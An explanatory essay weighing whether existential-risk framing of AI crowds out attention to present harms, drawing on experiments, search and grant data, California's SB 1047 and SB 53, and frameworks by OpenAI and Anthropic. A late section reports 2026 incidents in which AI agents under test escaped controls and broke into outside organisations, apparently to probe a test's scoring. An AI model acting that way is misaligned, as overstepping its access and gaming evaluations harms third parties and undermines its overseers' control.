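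Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. A fourth group, the control, read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much impact they would have, though not every study included all three ratings.

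The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings, in points on the scale. A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, some of which would fall below 0.05 by luck, so they also calculated p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
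|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | **−0.42** | 0.051 |
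| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most ratings for immediate harm rose slightly, when they should have fallen if the distraction hypothesis were true of individuals. In Study 3, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which a supporter of the distraction hypothesis could fairly cite. It is clearly significant before the adjustment but narrowly misses the usual threshold after it. Perhaps job losses look smaller to someone who has just read about extinction. But the fall did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.18 to +0.40 for the Study 3 result, which is compatible with a small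 fall but not with one of 0.42. The two studies also differed in design. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated one randomly chosen statement per type of outcome, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them.

Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They are much weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can give every risk the highest rating, but a committee has time for only a few hearings and has to choose among risks. The participants also read the headlines once and answered straight away, while a legislator's adviser may hear the same framing from the same colleagues for years. And a law can depend on a few dozen people who are very different from the general public. An experiment that asked legislative staff to divide a fixed budget among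 risks after reading the headlines would come closer to testing the critics' claim.

### Stories that widen attention

A framing can also make people think of more risks. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people to describe the uses, benefits and possible harms of an AI health product on a form. One group filled in the form directly. Another first read short AI-written stories in which such products helped or harmed someone. A third discussed the stories with simulated experts before filling in the form.

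Two coders sorted the harms into 17 types. In the group without stories, three types (damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and invasion of privacy) made up 79 per cent of the answers. Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread, was 2.33 bits in that group, 2.93 in the group that read stories and 3.70 in the group that discussed them. These values correspond to five, about eight and thirteen equally common types of harm. Only the discussion group mentioned cultural harms, political harms or violence that uses technology.

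The sample was very small, with about 15 people per group, and most participants had technical backgrounds. The coders agreed only moderately on harms (kappa = 0.44). Participants may also have just repeated harms they heard from the stories and simulated experts. That would still matter for governance, because officials hear stories too. Zhao and colleagues used stories about particular patients and products, and a story about the end of humanity might not widen anyone's list of harms. Despite these limits, the experiment undermines the assumption that thinking about hypothetical futures must narrow attention.

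### Searches, hearings and grants

The spring of 2023 was a good time to test whether attention to existential risk displaces other concerns about AI. In March, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a pause in AI development, and in May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. If displacement occurs, interest in the other concerns should have dropped.

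On the whole, attention to existential risk did not draw attention away from other concerns about AI. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" were half a standard deviation higher after that spring than in the months before it, and searches for "AI ethics" were a full standard deviation higher. Several well-known critics of the industry gained Twitter followers faster than before. A statistical model of the search data, meant to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally, showed mostly small effects in both directions. A rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI.

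The weak point is that GPT-4 came out in the same month as the pause letter. A popular new product could have raised interest in every AI topic and hidden some displacement. The model assumes that no other unmeasured event affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe of that spring. Searches also measure what readers look for, so a researcher would have to count articles to learn what editors chose to print.

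Grants are a closer measure of what the critics fear losing. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which is almost four times as much per year. Ford's annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, and in October 2025 a coalition of ten foundations announced a further $500 million over five years for AI that serves people and communities. These figures rule out a collapse in funding, but they can't show how much these groups would have received without talk of extinction. Funders also often take months to change course.

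The evidence from official agendas in 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as severe risks. At the Bletchley summit, however, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects connected with existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The British organisers replied that present harms were better handled in existing international and national processes.

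The clearest cases of institutions dropping work on present harms came later. They include the British and American decisions of 2025 on bias and misinformation, and the EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI in a 2026 package simplifying its digital rules. Concerns about security, competition and growth fit these decisions better than fear of extinction does. A defender of the distraction hypothesis could reply that the British institute had focused on severe risks from the start, which made bias easy to drop.

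An up-to-date test would code by risk every hearing that a few legislative committees held from before ChatGPT to the present, along with the budgets of the agencies that report to them. Displacement would appear as a fall in the number of hearings on present harms. If only their share fell, the committees might just have added hearings on other subjects.

### Taking the distraction argument apart

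Critics of the existential risk framing usually have an explanation of how it does harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this explanation from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write proposals about future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does now. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from those harms.

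They accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. They also accept that executives are prominent in policy debates. But tobacco and energy executives were prominent too, while playing down the dangers of their products. Power and money therefore explain the executives' influence without any appeal to extinction risk.

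Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing about companies. They see little evidence that companies steer discussion towards future risks, and give the example of Google, which withdrew an image generator in 2024 because it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. One withdrawn product is weak evidence of company policy in general. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are better evidence, because they reserve the strictest procedures for catastrophic or severe risks. This supports the critics' claim that there is a focus on such risks, but not their claim about what caused it.

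As evidence about politicians, Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The example is weaker now, because a year after the veto Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. But California also passed a law on companion chatbots, so its legislators did not work only on catastrophic risk.

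The argument depends most on its second premise, which assumes that attention is zero-sum. Swoboda and colleagues deny this but concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer worried about bias might put its effort into cleaning the training data, which might do nothing to stop a model from escaping control. They conclude that the claims about distraction are "largely unsupported". That is a fair verdict on the critics' evidence, but the claims could still be true. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. His affiliation matters less here than it would in a survey of experts, because readers can check the argument premise by premise.

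### From SB 1047 to the veto

A researcher can test whether a framing changed a legal text with *process tracing*, which means reconstructing the steps that led to the text and asking what each rival explanation predicts at every step. If campaigners focused on catastrophic risks shaped a law's list of risks, they must have been involved before the list was written, but early involvement is only weak evidence that they shaped it. Strong evidence, such as an email in which a drafter says they removed discrimination from the list to keep the focus on extinction, is rare.

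The path to SB 53 began with SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes the bill as aiming to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction. According to *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (West Hawaii Today, 2024), developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm and be able to switch off the models they controlled.

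Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares how SB 1047 and the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights use the word "safety". In the Blueprint it covers discrimination and the ordinary operation of a system, while in SB 1047 it mainly means preventing mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could pass one standard and fail the other. Wang traces SB 1047's meaning to early computer scientists' fears of machines that escape human control.

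The comparison shows that a different definition was available. The bill's sponsorship is better evidence that the framing influenced it. One of SB 1047's sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organisation had published the 2023 statement on extinction, so people who held the framing were involved from early on. But legislators commonly write one bill per problem, and California already had laws against discrimination, so the framing isn't needed to explain why the bill was limited to severe harm.

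AB 2930, a California bill against discrimination by automated decision tools, is a more awkward case. It died at the end of August 2024, within days of SB 1047's passage. If the distraction hypothesis is right, legislators or campaigners dropped AB 2930 because SB 1047 had used up their time. Under the lobbying explanation, the bill died because of business opposition that would have existed without SB 1047. Businesses did oppose AB 2930, but they also opposed SB 1047, which passed. Interviews with the legislators who let AB 2930 die could help decide between the two explanations.

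The State Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Elon Musk supported it, while OpenAI and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi were among its critics. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and said early in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

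Newsom's stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that he also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that any regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". As an alternative to the bill, he pointed to those he had recently signed on "specific known risks" such as deepfakes.

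Newsom's stated objections to the 2024 bill also apply to SB 53, which he signed a year later. Both cover only the largest models and ignore whether a model helps to decide who gets a job. If those objections had been decisive in 2024, he should have rejected SB 53 too. His decision to sign it casts doubt on the reading that he rejected the catastrophic framing in favour of one based on present uses.

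The two bills differ most in what they demand of companies. SB 1047 would have imposed a form of liability on developers, as Gluck notes, along with a state board to oversee them. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their policies, follow them and report incidents. Fear of liability and pressure from the industry therefore explain Newsom's change of mind better than his remarks on scope do. But Zvi argues in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that SB 1047 mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it, which would make the two bills more alike than their opponents claimed and this explanation less certain.

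### The expert report

In the same month as the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to advise the state on AI. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version in June. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe the governor's request in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* as covering the "deployment, use, and governance of generative AI", but they concentrated on frontier models, which they say matched their understanding of what he wanted. They explicitly left out AI's effects on work, the environmental effects of data centres and the full range of misuse.

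This is a rare documented case of narrowing. The draft received more than 60 comments, and some commenters wanted more attention to jobs, education and particular uses of AI. The working group listed these subjects as directions for later work, so it left them out deliberately. But Bommasani and colleagues give their remit as the reason, and never argue that catastrophe matters more than employment.

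Bommasani and colleagues' treatment of evidence may have mattered more. Citing an international scientific report, they separate risks with clear evidence of harm, including scams, bias, privacy violations and sexual images made without consent, from those with growing but incomplete evidence, including biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control. They argue that evidence includes simulations, historical comparisons and scientific reasoning, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive harm. This definition made it possible to meet Governor Newsom's demand for empirical evidence and still legislate on disasters that had not happened, although that demand might have been expected to put the better-documented risks first.

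They also had new facts to report. Since the veto, OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards because it could not rule out a similar danger. A reader persuaded by these warnings can explain why legislators took biological weapons more seriously in 2025 without appealing to a framing. A sceptic will reply that the companies produced the evidence and that they test for the risks they have already chosen to track.

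Three historical comparisons support the report's recommendations:

- **The early internet.** Its designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's program spread to between 5 and 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day, but the weaknesses it exposed persisted. The lesson drawn is to build in safety early.
- **Tobacco.** Companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while publicly encouraging doubt. The first federal warning, required in 1966, was a single line on the packet. The lesson is to make companies disclose what they know.
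- **Fossil fuels.** Energy companies modelled global warming quite accurately from the 1960s to the 1980s and stressed uncertainty in public. The lesson is to have outsiders check the companies' claims.

In the tobacco and energy cases, companies knew about a danger and hid it, so the obvious remedy was disclosure. This pattern fits a laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its own model. It fits biased hiring less well, because the developer may not know how an employer will use the model, and the harm appears only in the employer's decisions. A comparison with the history of employment discrimination would have suggested other remedies, such as a right to appeal. Some commenters also objected to the choice of cases because, they said, AI companies are more open than tobacco or oil companies were.

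The comparisons are also relevant to the fear of liability. Bommasani and colleagues point out that tobacco companies paid more than $200 billion after years of lawsuits, and that developers with good, verified safety practices could reduce their exposure to such lawsuits. Transparency became the cheaper option for a company that had fought SB 1047 over liability.

### What changed in SB 53

In July 2025, a few weeks after the final report, Wiener added the main transparency duties to SB 53 and said he was following the working group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, a year to the day after his veto. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes a tumultuous year of negotiations, during which Congress might have overridden state rules. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial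 intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presents the law as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation.

The report can't be the origin of SB 53's list of dangers, because SB 1047 already included weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks before the report came out. It probably did influence the law's duties to publish safety information, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, since it recommended all three and Wiener credited it.

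Ease of measurement and the interests of start-ups explain the threshold for coverage better than any framing of future AI does. Bommasani and colleagues advised against using computing power alone, because it predicts risk poorly, and against general measures of company size. They preferred tests of risk and measures of a model's effect on the public, but admitted that both have practical problems. Legislators instead combined computing power with annual revenue, which are both easy to measure before a model is released. The revenue limit also spares small companies the heaviest duties.

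| Feature of SB 53 | Best-supported cause | Main rival |
|---|---|---|
| It names only catastrophic risks | The framing of SB 1047's sponsors, carried over | Other laws already covered many present harms |
| It requires disclosure instead of reasonable care | Industry opposition and fear of liability | The expert report's case for transparency |
| It covers only very large developers | Ease of measurement and protection of small companies | A belief that only the largest models are dangerous |
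| It requires reports of a few kinds of incident | Advice to start with a narrow definition so that reports stay useful | The catastrophic framing |

The entry for the first feature matters most for the distraction hypothesis, and its evidence is circumstantial. It shows that people with a catastrophic framing supplied the list, but not that they prevented a broader law that could otherwise have passed. The industry would probably have fought a law covering hiring and manipulation even harder, as the failure of AB 2930 suggests.

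### Evidence that could settle the question

Comparing places can test whether a framing is enough to produce a narrow law. Officials in Brussels heard the same warnings about extinction as officials in Sacramento, yet the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess manipulation and to consider fundamental rights. So these warnings don't automatically push other risks out of a text. Europe's different legal tradition may have kept those risks in, which would mean that the framing narrows laws only where rights are weaker.

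The strongest evidence would be a record of someone removing a risk from a draft, together with the reason. Such records exist for the American and British decisions of 2025, where the stated reasons were security, competition or a narrower job for an institute. The closest equivalent for SB 53 is the working group's statement about its remit. A researcher could still ask Wiener's staff and the bill's sponsors whether anyone proposed a clause on discrimination or manipulation. If nobody did, the framing may have kept the idea from coming up, which is the hardest kind of influence to prove. Lobbying becomes the better explanation if someone proposed such a clause and the sponsors refused it because it would have lost them votes.

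## Judging whether a narrow scope is justified

Even if fear of catastrophe led California's legislators to leave hiring out of SB 53, that would not show that they chose badly. A law that deals well with a few risks can be more valuable than one that mentions many. The case for a narrow scope depends on whether the risks inside it deserve special rules and whether the risks outside it are adequately dealt with elsewhere.

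### Arguments for a narrow scope

The usual defence starts from the size of the harm. After a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, the philosopher Huw Price made the general argument, in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had predicted the fault six months earlier and argued against the launch the day before. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the real figure was about 1 in 100. For AI that could end the human species, he suggests a very crude upper limit on risk based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident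 per ten million flights.

Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of deaths shows why he wants such a strict limit. A shuttle launch with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster carried an expected loss of 0.07 lives, while a 1 in 10 million chance of killing all eight billion people would carry an expected loss of 800. The comparison is loose because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, so the limit could apply to each model, each year or the whole development of the technology.

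Critics call this kind of reasoning "Pascal's mugging" because, if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. The strength of his reply depends on those estimates, which he admits are often imprecise and contested.

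Price's principle also justifies less than some of its users want. It lowers the bar for taking a risk seriously, but it doesn't justify ignoring other risks, and Price wants regulation to deal with short-term and long-term risks together. It also doesn't settle how strict the response should be, because false alarms can do harm too. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss this harm in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They call a government intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that each of these features requires a stronger justification. A small chance of disaster can therefore justify requiring a company to test for a danger, but not banning the publication of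 models.

Irreversibility is a separate reason for a narrow scope. A court can compensate a rejected job applicant, but nobody could compensate the victims of human extinction. Critics can fairly answer that many everyday harms are also permanent for the person who suffers them. The World Internet Conference report offers a way to address both points, which is to sort situations by urgency and possible consequences. It reserves tests before deployment mainly for urgent dangers whose effects could be widespread and hard to reverse. Slowly accumulating effects get long-term monitoring, fast-spreading but local harms get quick containment, and the rest get routine management. Every risk therefore gets a response, and only pre-deployment testing, the strictest tool, has a narrow scope.

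Defenders of SB 53 can also point out that discrimination was already illegal in California, whereas no state law had required developers to assess whether a model might escape their control. This is a good reason for a narrow statute if somebody enforces the existing laws. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that separate frameworks for separate risks leave "blind spots" where dangers can build up unnoticed. Even if each agency does its own job properly, nobody may be watching how the problems affect one another.

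The last argument for a narrow scope is that few people can test for the worst dangers, so their time should go where it matters most. The argument is strongest for biological weapons, because a realistic test takes a laboratory and months of work. It is much weaker as a reason to leave out bias, since comparing how a model treats job applicants doesn't require expertise in virology. To justify leaving out bias on these grounds, a company would have to show that the two kinds of test compete for the same staff, money or computing power.

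### What a trial found about a risk tracked in advance

The best public test of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology shows how much work it can take to answer one question. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

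Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence. The *risk ratio*, which is the first success rate divided by the second, was 0.79. But with only nine successes in total, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. At the ends of that range, AI would cut a success rate of 6.6 per cent to under 2 per cent or raise it to about 17 per cent.

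Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success in a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

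The trial is poor evidence for dropping biological weapons from a safety framework. It doesn't rule out a large benefit from AI, and it covers models from mid-2025, which much more capable ones have since overtaken. It also tested beginners, so it doesn't measure how much AI would help a trained biologist. Sceptics can still use the trial to argue that companies have exaggerated the biological danger. AI models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet they often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

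By Price's standard, such an uncertain result isn't nearly enough reason to set aside a danger that could kill millions. A narrow range close to 1, from a larger trial with current models, would be a much better reason. The trial does weaken the case for treating high scores on written tests as proof of danger. A company that reserves its strictest rules for measurable risks should find out whether its measurements predict what people can do in a laboratory.

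### Arguments against a narrow scope

The trial also adds to the complaint about using measurability as a criterion, because even when a danger can be tested, the easiest test may mislead. The best defense of the criterion is that a rule needs an observable trigger. If a law required companies to stop whenever a model "damages public trust", regulators could stop almost any release or none, and a court could hardly tell whether they had acted fairly. This is a good reason not to set a release threshold for manipulation before anyone can measure it, but it doesn't justify leaving manipulation out of the monitoring and research needed to develop a measure.

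SB 53's single-incident rule misses losses that add up across many incidents. Kasirzadeh's work on accumulative risk makes the most ambitious case against a narrow scope, arguing that small harms can also interact until they threaten civilisation.

She contrasts two hypotheses. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, an existential catastrophe is a large, abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. The philosopher Toby Ord includes this in his definition, writing that such a catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes permanent collapse.

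A disturbance, such as a fault in a trading program, starts in one place and spreads to connected systems, which may amplify it or feed it back to where it began. When the damage passes a critical threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. Kasirzadeh compares the build-up to greenhouse gases, since each emission is minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, people censor themselves because they are being watched, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals control networks of hijacked household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots spread, and governments can't coordinate a response because trust broke down long before the attack. Regional conflicts grow into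 wars.

The trigger in this story is a cyberattack, which SB 53 and most company frameworks already cover. Narrow rules could therefore prevent this ending, but they would do nothing about the distrust and unemployment that made the attack so destructive. A different shock might have the same effect later.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. One is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread fast, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. The other objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. She calls this complexity an advantage because it encourages detailed monitoring, but she also lists how to identify early warning signs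 as an open question. Until researchers identify some, regulators won't know when to act.

Current evidence supports parts of the mechanism. The World Internet Conference report cites the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, which found that generative AI depends on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and models. A failure at one supplier could disrupt many banks at once. The report also cites the Bank of Korea, which found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of the lost jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. The Bank of Korea could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring. Neither finding shows that society is losing its capacity to recover.

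The accumulative hypothesis still changes the argument about severity. If a gradual collapse would be as bad as a sudden one, Price's low bar applies to both, and a legislator can't exclude manipulation or economic disruption merely because each incident is small. This argument doesn't cover every harm, since Kasirzadeh accepts that some social risks have no existential implications. The case for rules on biased hiring rests on fairness to applicants, whether or not civilisation is in danger.

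A company might reply that its safety framework is the wrong place to deal with accumulative risk. OpenAI can test a model on virology, but it can't measure trust in elections or control what its competitors release. Kasirzadeh's proposal partly supports this view. She recommends central control for decisive risks, similar to nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. Companies would still have to supply some of the data, since only they can see how millions of people use their products.

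The remaining argument against a narrow scope is that some people had no say in it. In their Issues in Science and Technology article, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha argue that experts tend to dismiss opponents as badly informed when the opponents actually have different ideas about how to live with a technology. Their example is insulin made with genetic engineering, the first major medical product of the research discussed at Asilomar. Thirty-five years after scientists first produced it, some Americans still could not afford it. A safety test would not have revealed this problem, because nothing was wrong with the product.

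Experts can reasonably argue that specialists should estimate how dangerous a virus is, because members of the public can't and may ask for rules on whatever was in the news that week. But deciding which harms deserve an estimate is partly a matter of values, and virologists have no special authority over that decision.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Both sides of this argument have to explain why AI agents entered the systems of real organisations during tests in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scoring worked. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations in tests dating back to April. The World Internet Conference report distinguishes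 between the two cases because OpenAI's agents got around controls, whereas Anthropic had misconfigured its test environments, which gave its models access to outside systems.

Several documents then in force already dealt with this kind of risk:

| Document | What it covered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Cyberattack, with thresholds and safeguards | Autonomy and the undermining of safeguards were only research topics, without thresholds |
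| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Loss of control, with tiers | OpenAI called most of the tiers exploratory |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Misaligned systems, with a threshold | A badly configured test can cause a break-in even if the model is below the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | Cyberattacks without human oversight, and evasion of control | Harm below the law's high threshold for casualties and damage |
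| EU Code of Practice | Cyber offence and loss of control, both of which signatories must assess | The developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

The risk was therefore among the best covered in AI governance, but the agents still got out, so coverage did not guarantee protection. OpenAI's thresholds for cyber capability didn't make up for the gaps in its monitoring. Still, the companies and legislators who wrote rules for such behaviour before it happened had identified a real problem. If they had waited for documented harms, they would have started work only after the break-ins.

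The charge that loss of control is speculative is now only partly true. Agents have already acted outside the limits set for them and harmed outsiders, but a system that humans can never bring back under control remains a forecast. OpenAI contained its agents, and nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents were trying to seize lasting power. People who worry about extinction can reasonably treat the incidents as a warning, like the worn seals that engineers noticed before the Challenger disaster, but not as examples of the outcome they fear.

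The incidents also fit the accumulative view fairly well. A badly configured test and incomplete monitoring are ordinary failures, and they led to an attack on another company without a superintelligent machine. A critic of existential risk could therefore argue that the incidents are purely a matter of computer security. Computer security may be the right field to handle them, but its ordinary rules are written for human attackers, and in these cases the attacker was a product under test.

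Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting AI companies whose tools somebody else misuses. That objection applies poorly here because the developers were running the agents themselves in July, so stricter rules on testing would fall on the party responsible.

### Measures that make sense in two rival futures

Much of the dispute about scope depends on forecasts. Legislators can't wait to see which forecast is right, but they can look for measures that would help under more than one. Two publications from April 2025 differ enough to test measures against. *AI 2027* describes a future in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They recommend reducing uncertainty and building *resilience*, the capacity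 to withstand and recover from harm, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters worse.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November, lists what the two camps agree on (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Three of its authors also wrote *AI 2027*. The table combines that list with recommendations that only one camp stresses. The last column gives a judgement on whether each measure would still be useful if the other camp's forecast came true.

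| Measure | Authors of *AI 2027* | Authors of *AI as Normal Technology* | Sensible under both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make developers disclose their safety measures, and have independent auditors check their systems | Support | Support | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers and independent safety researchers | Support | Support | Yes |
| Build technical expertise in government | Support | Support | Yes |
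| Keep current AI from controlling critical systems on its own | Support, but might hand over some decisions later | Support | Yes |
| Watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret | Support | Support | Yes |
| Research how to make AI behave as intended | Essential before AI matches top humans | Helpful, alongside other controls | Yes, with different urgency |
| Help AI products spread through the economy | Generally good | A central aim | Mostly |
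| Screen orders for synthetic DNA and strengthen the cyber defences of hospitals and schools | No joint statement | Support | Yes |
| Restrict the release of powerful models | No joint statement | Oppose as the main defence | Disputed |

Both camps want companies to disclose more and let outsiders check their work, even though they differ greatly about timing. In late 2025, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for when AI would match top humans at virtually everything. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that humans would outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

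Kapoor and Narayanan complained in 2026 that the US federal government had still taken no concrete action on shared measures such as transparency and auditing. State legislators have done more, with California requiring disclosure and Illinois set to require audits. Neither law depends on superintelligence arriving soon.

The case for DNA screening doesn't depend on a forecast, because screening would obstruct a bioterrorist whether or not AI had helped. The same is true of better cyber defences. Restrictions on models are harder to judge. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that widely available models are only months behind the most advanced ones, so restrictions would gain little time. But if AI soon began to improve itself rapidly, even a few months could matter a great deal.

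Two camps could agree on a measure and both be mistaken. They agreed, for instance, that AI would mostly remain a tool and be unable to operate alone for long periods until it matched top humans. The three-day attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against that claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* also considers a "mirage" view, in which people have oversold AI and the main dangers include fraud, wasted money and premature deployment. On that view, Narayanan's advice to policymakers to "promote diffusion", given in *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, is partly bad. Disclosure and audits would still make sense, because they also help expose products that don't work.

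The list of shared measures also includes nothing specific to discrimination, intimate images or emotional dependence. Two groups can disagree completely about how fast AI will advance and still leave out the same harms.

### Ways to reopen a scope

A narrow scope is easier to defend if the company that set it can be proved wrong and has to respond. The simplest method is to publish a list of excluded risks, stating which criterion each risk fails, who else deals with it and what evidence would change the decision. OpenAI never said which criterion persuasion fails. Safety engineers already document the level of risk they accept, as Feakins and colleagues describe. There is little evidence that such lists make companies add risks to their scope, and the lists could become what engineers call "shelf-ware", safety documents that nobody opens again. But if a stated reason turns out to be false,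 critics can point that out.

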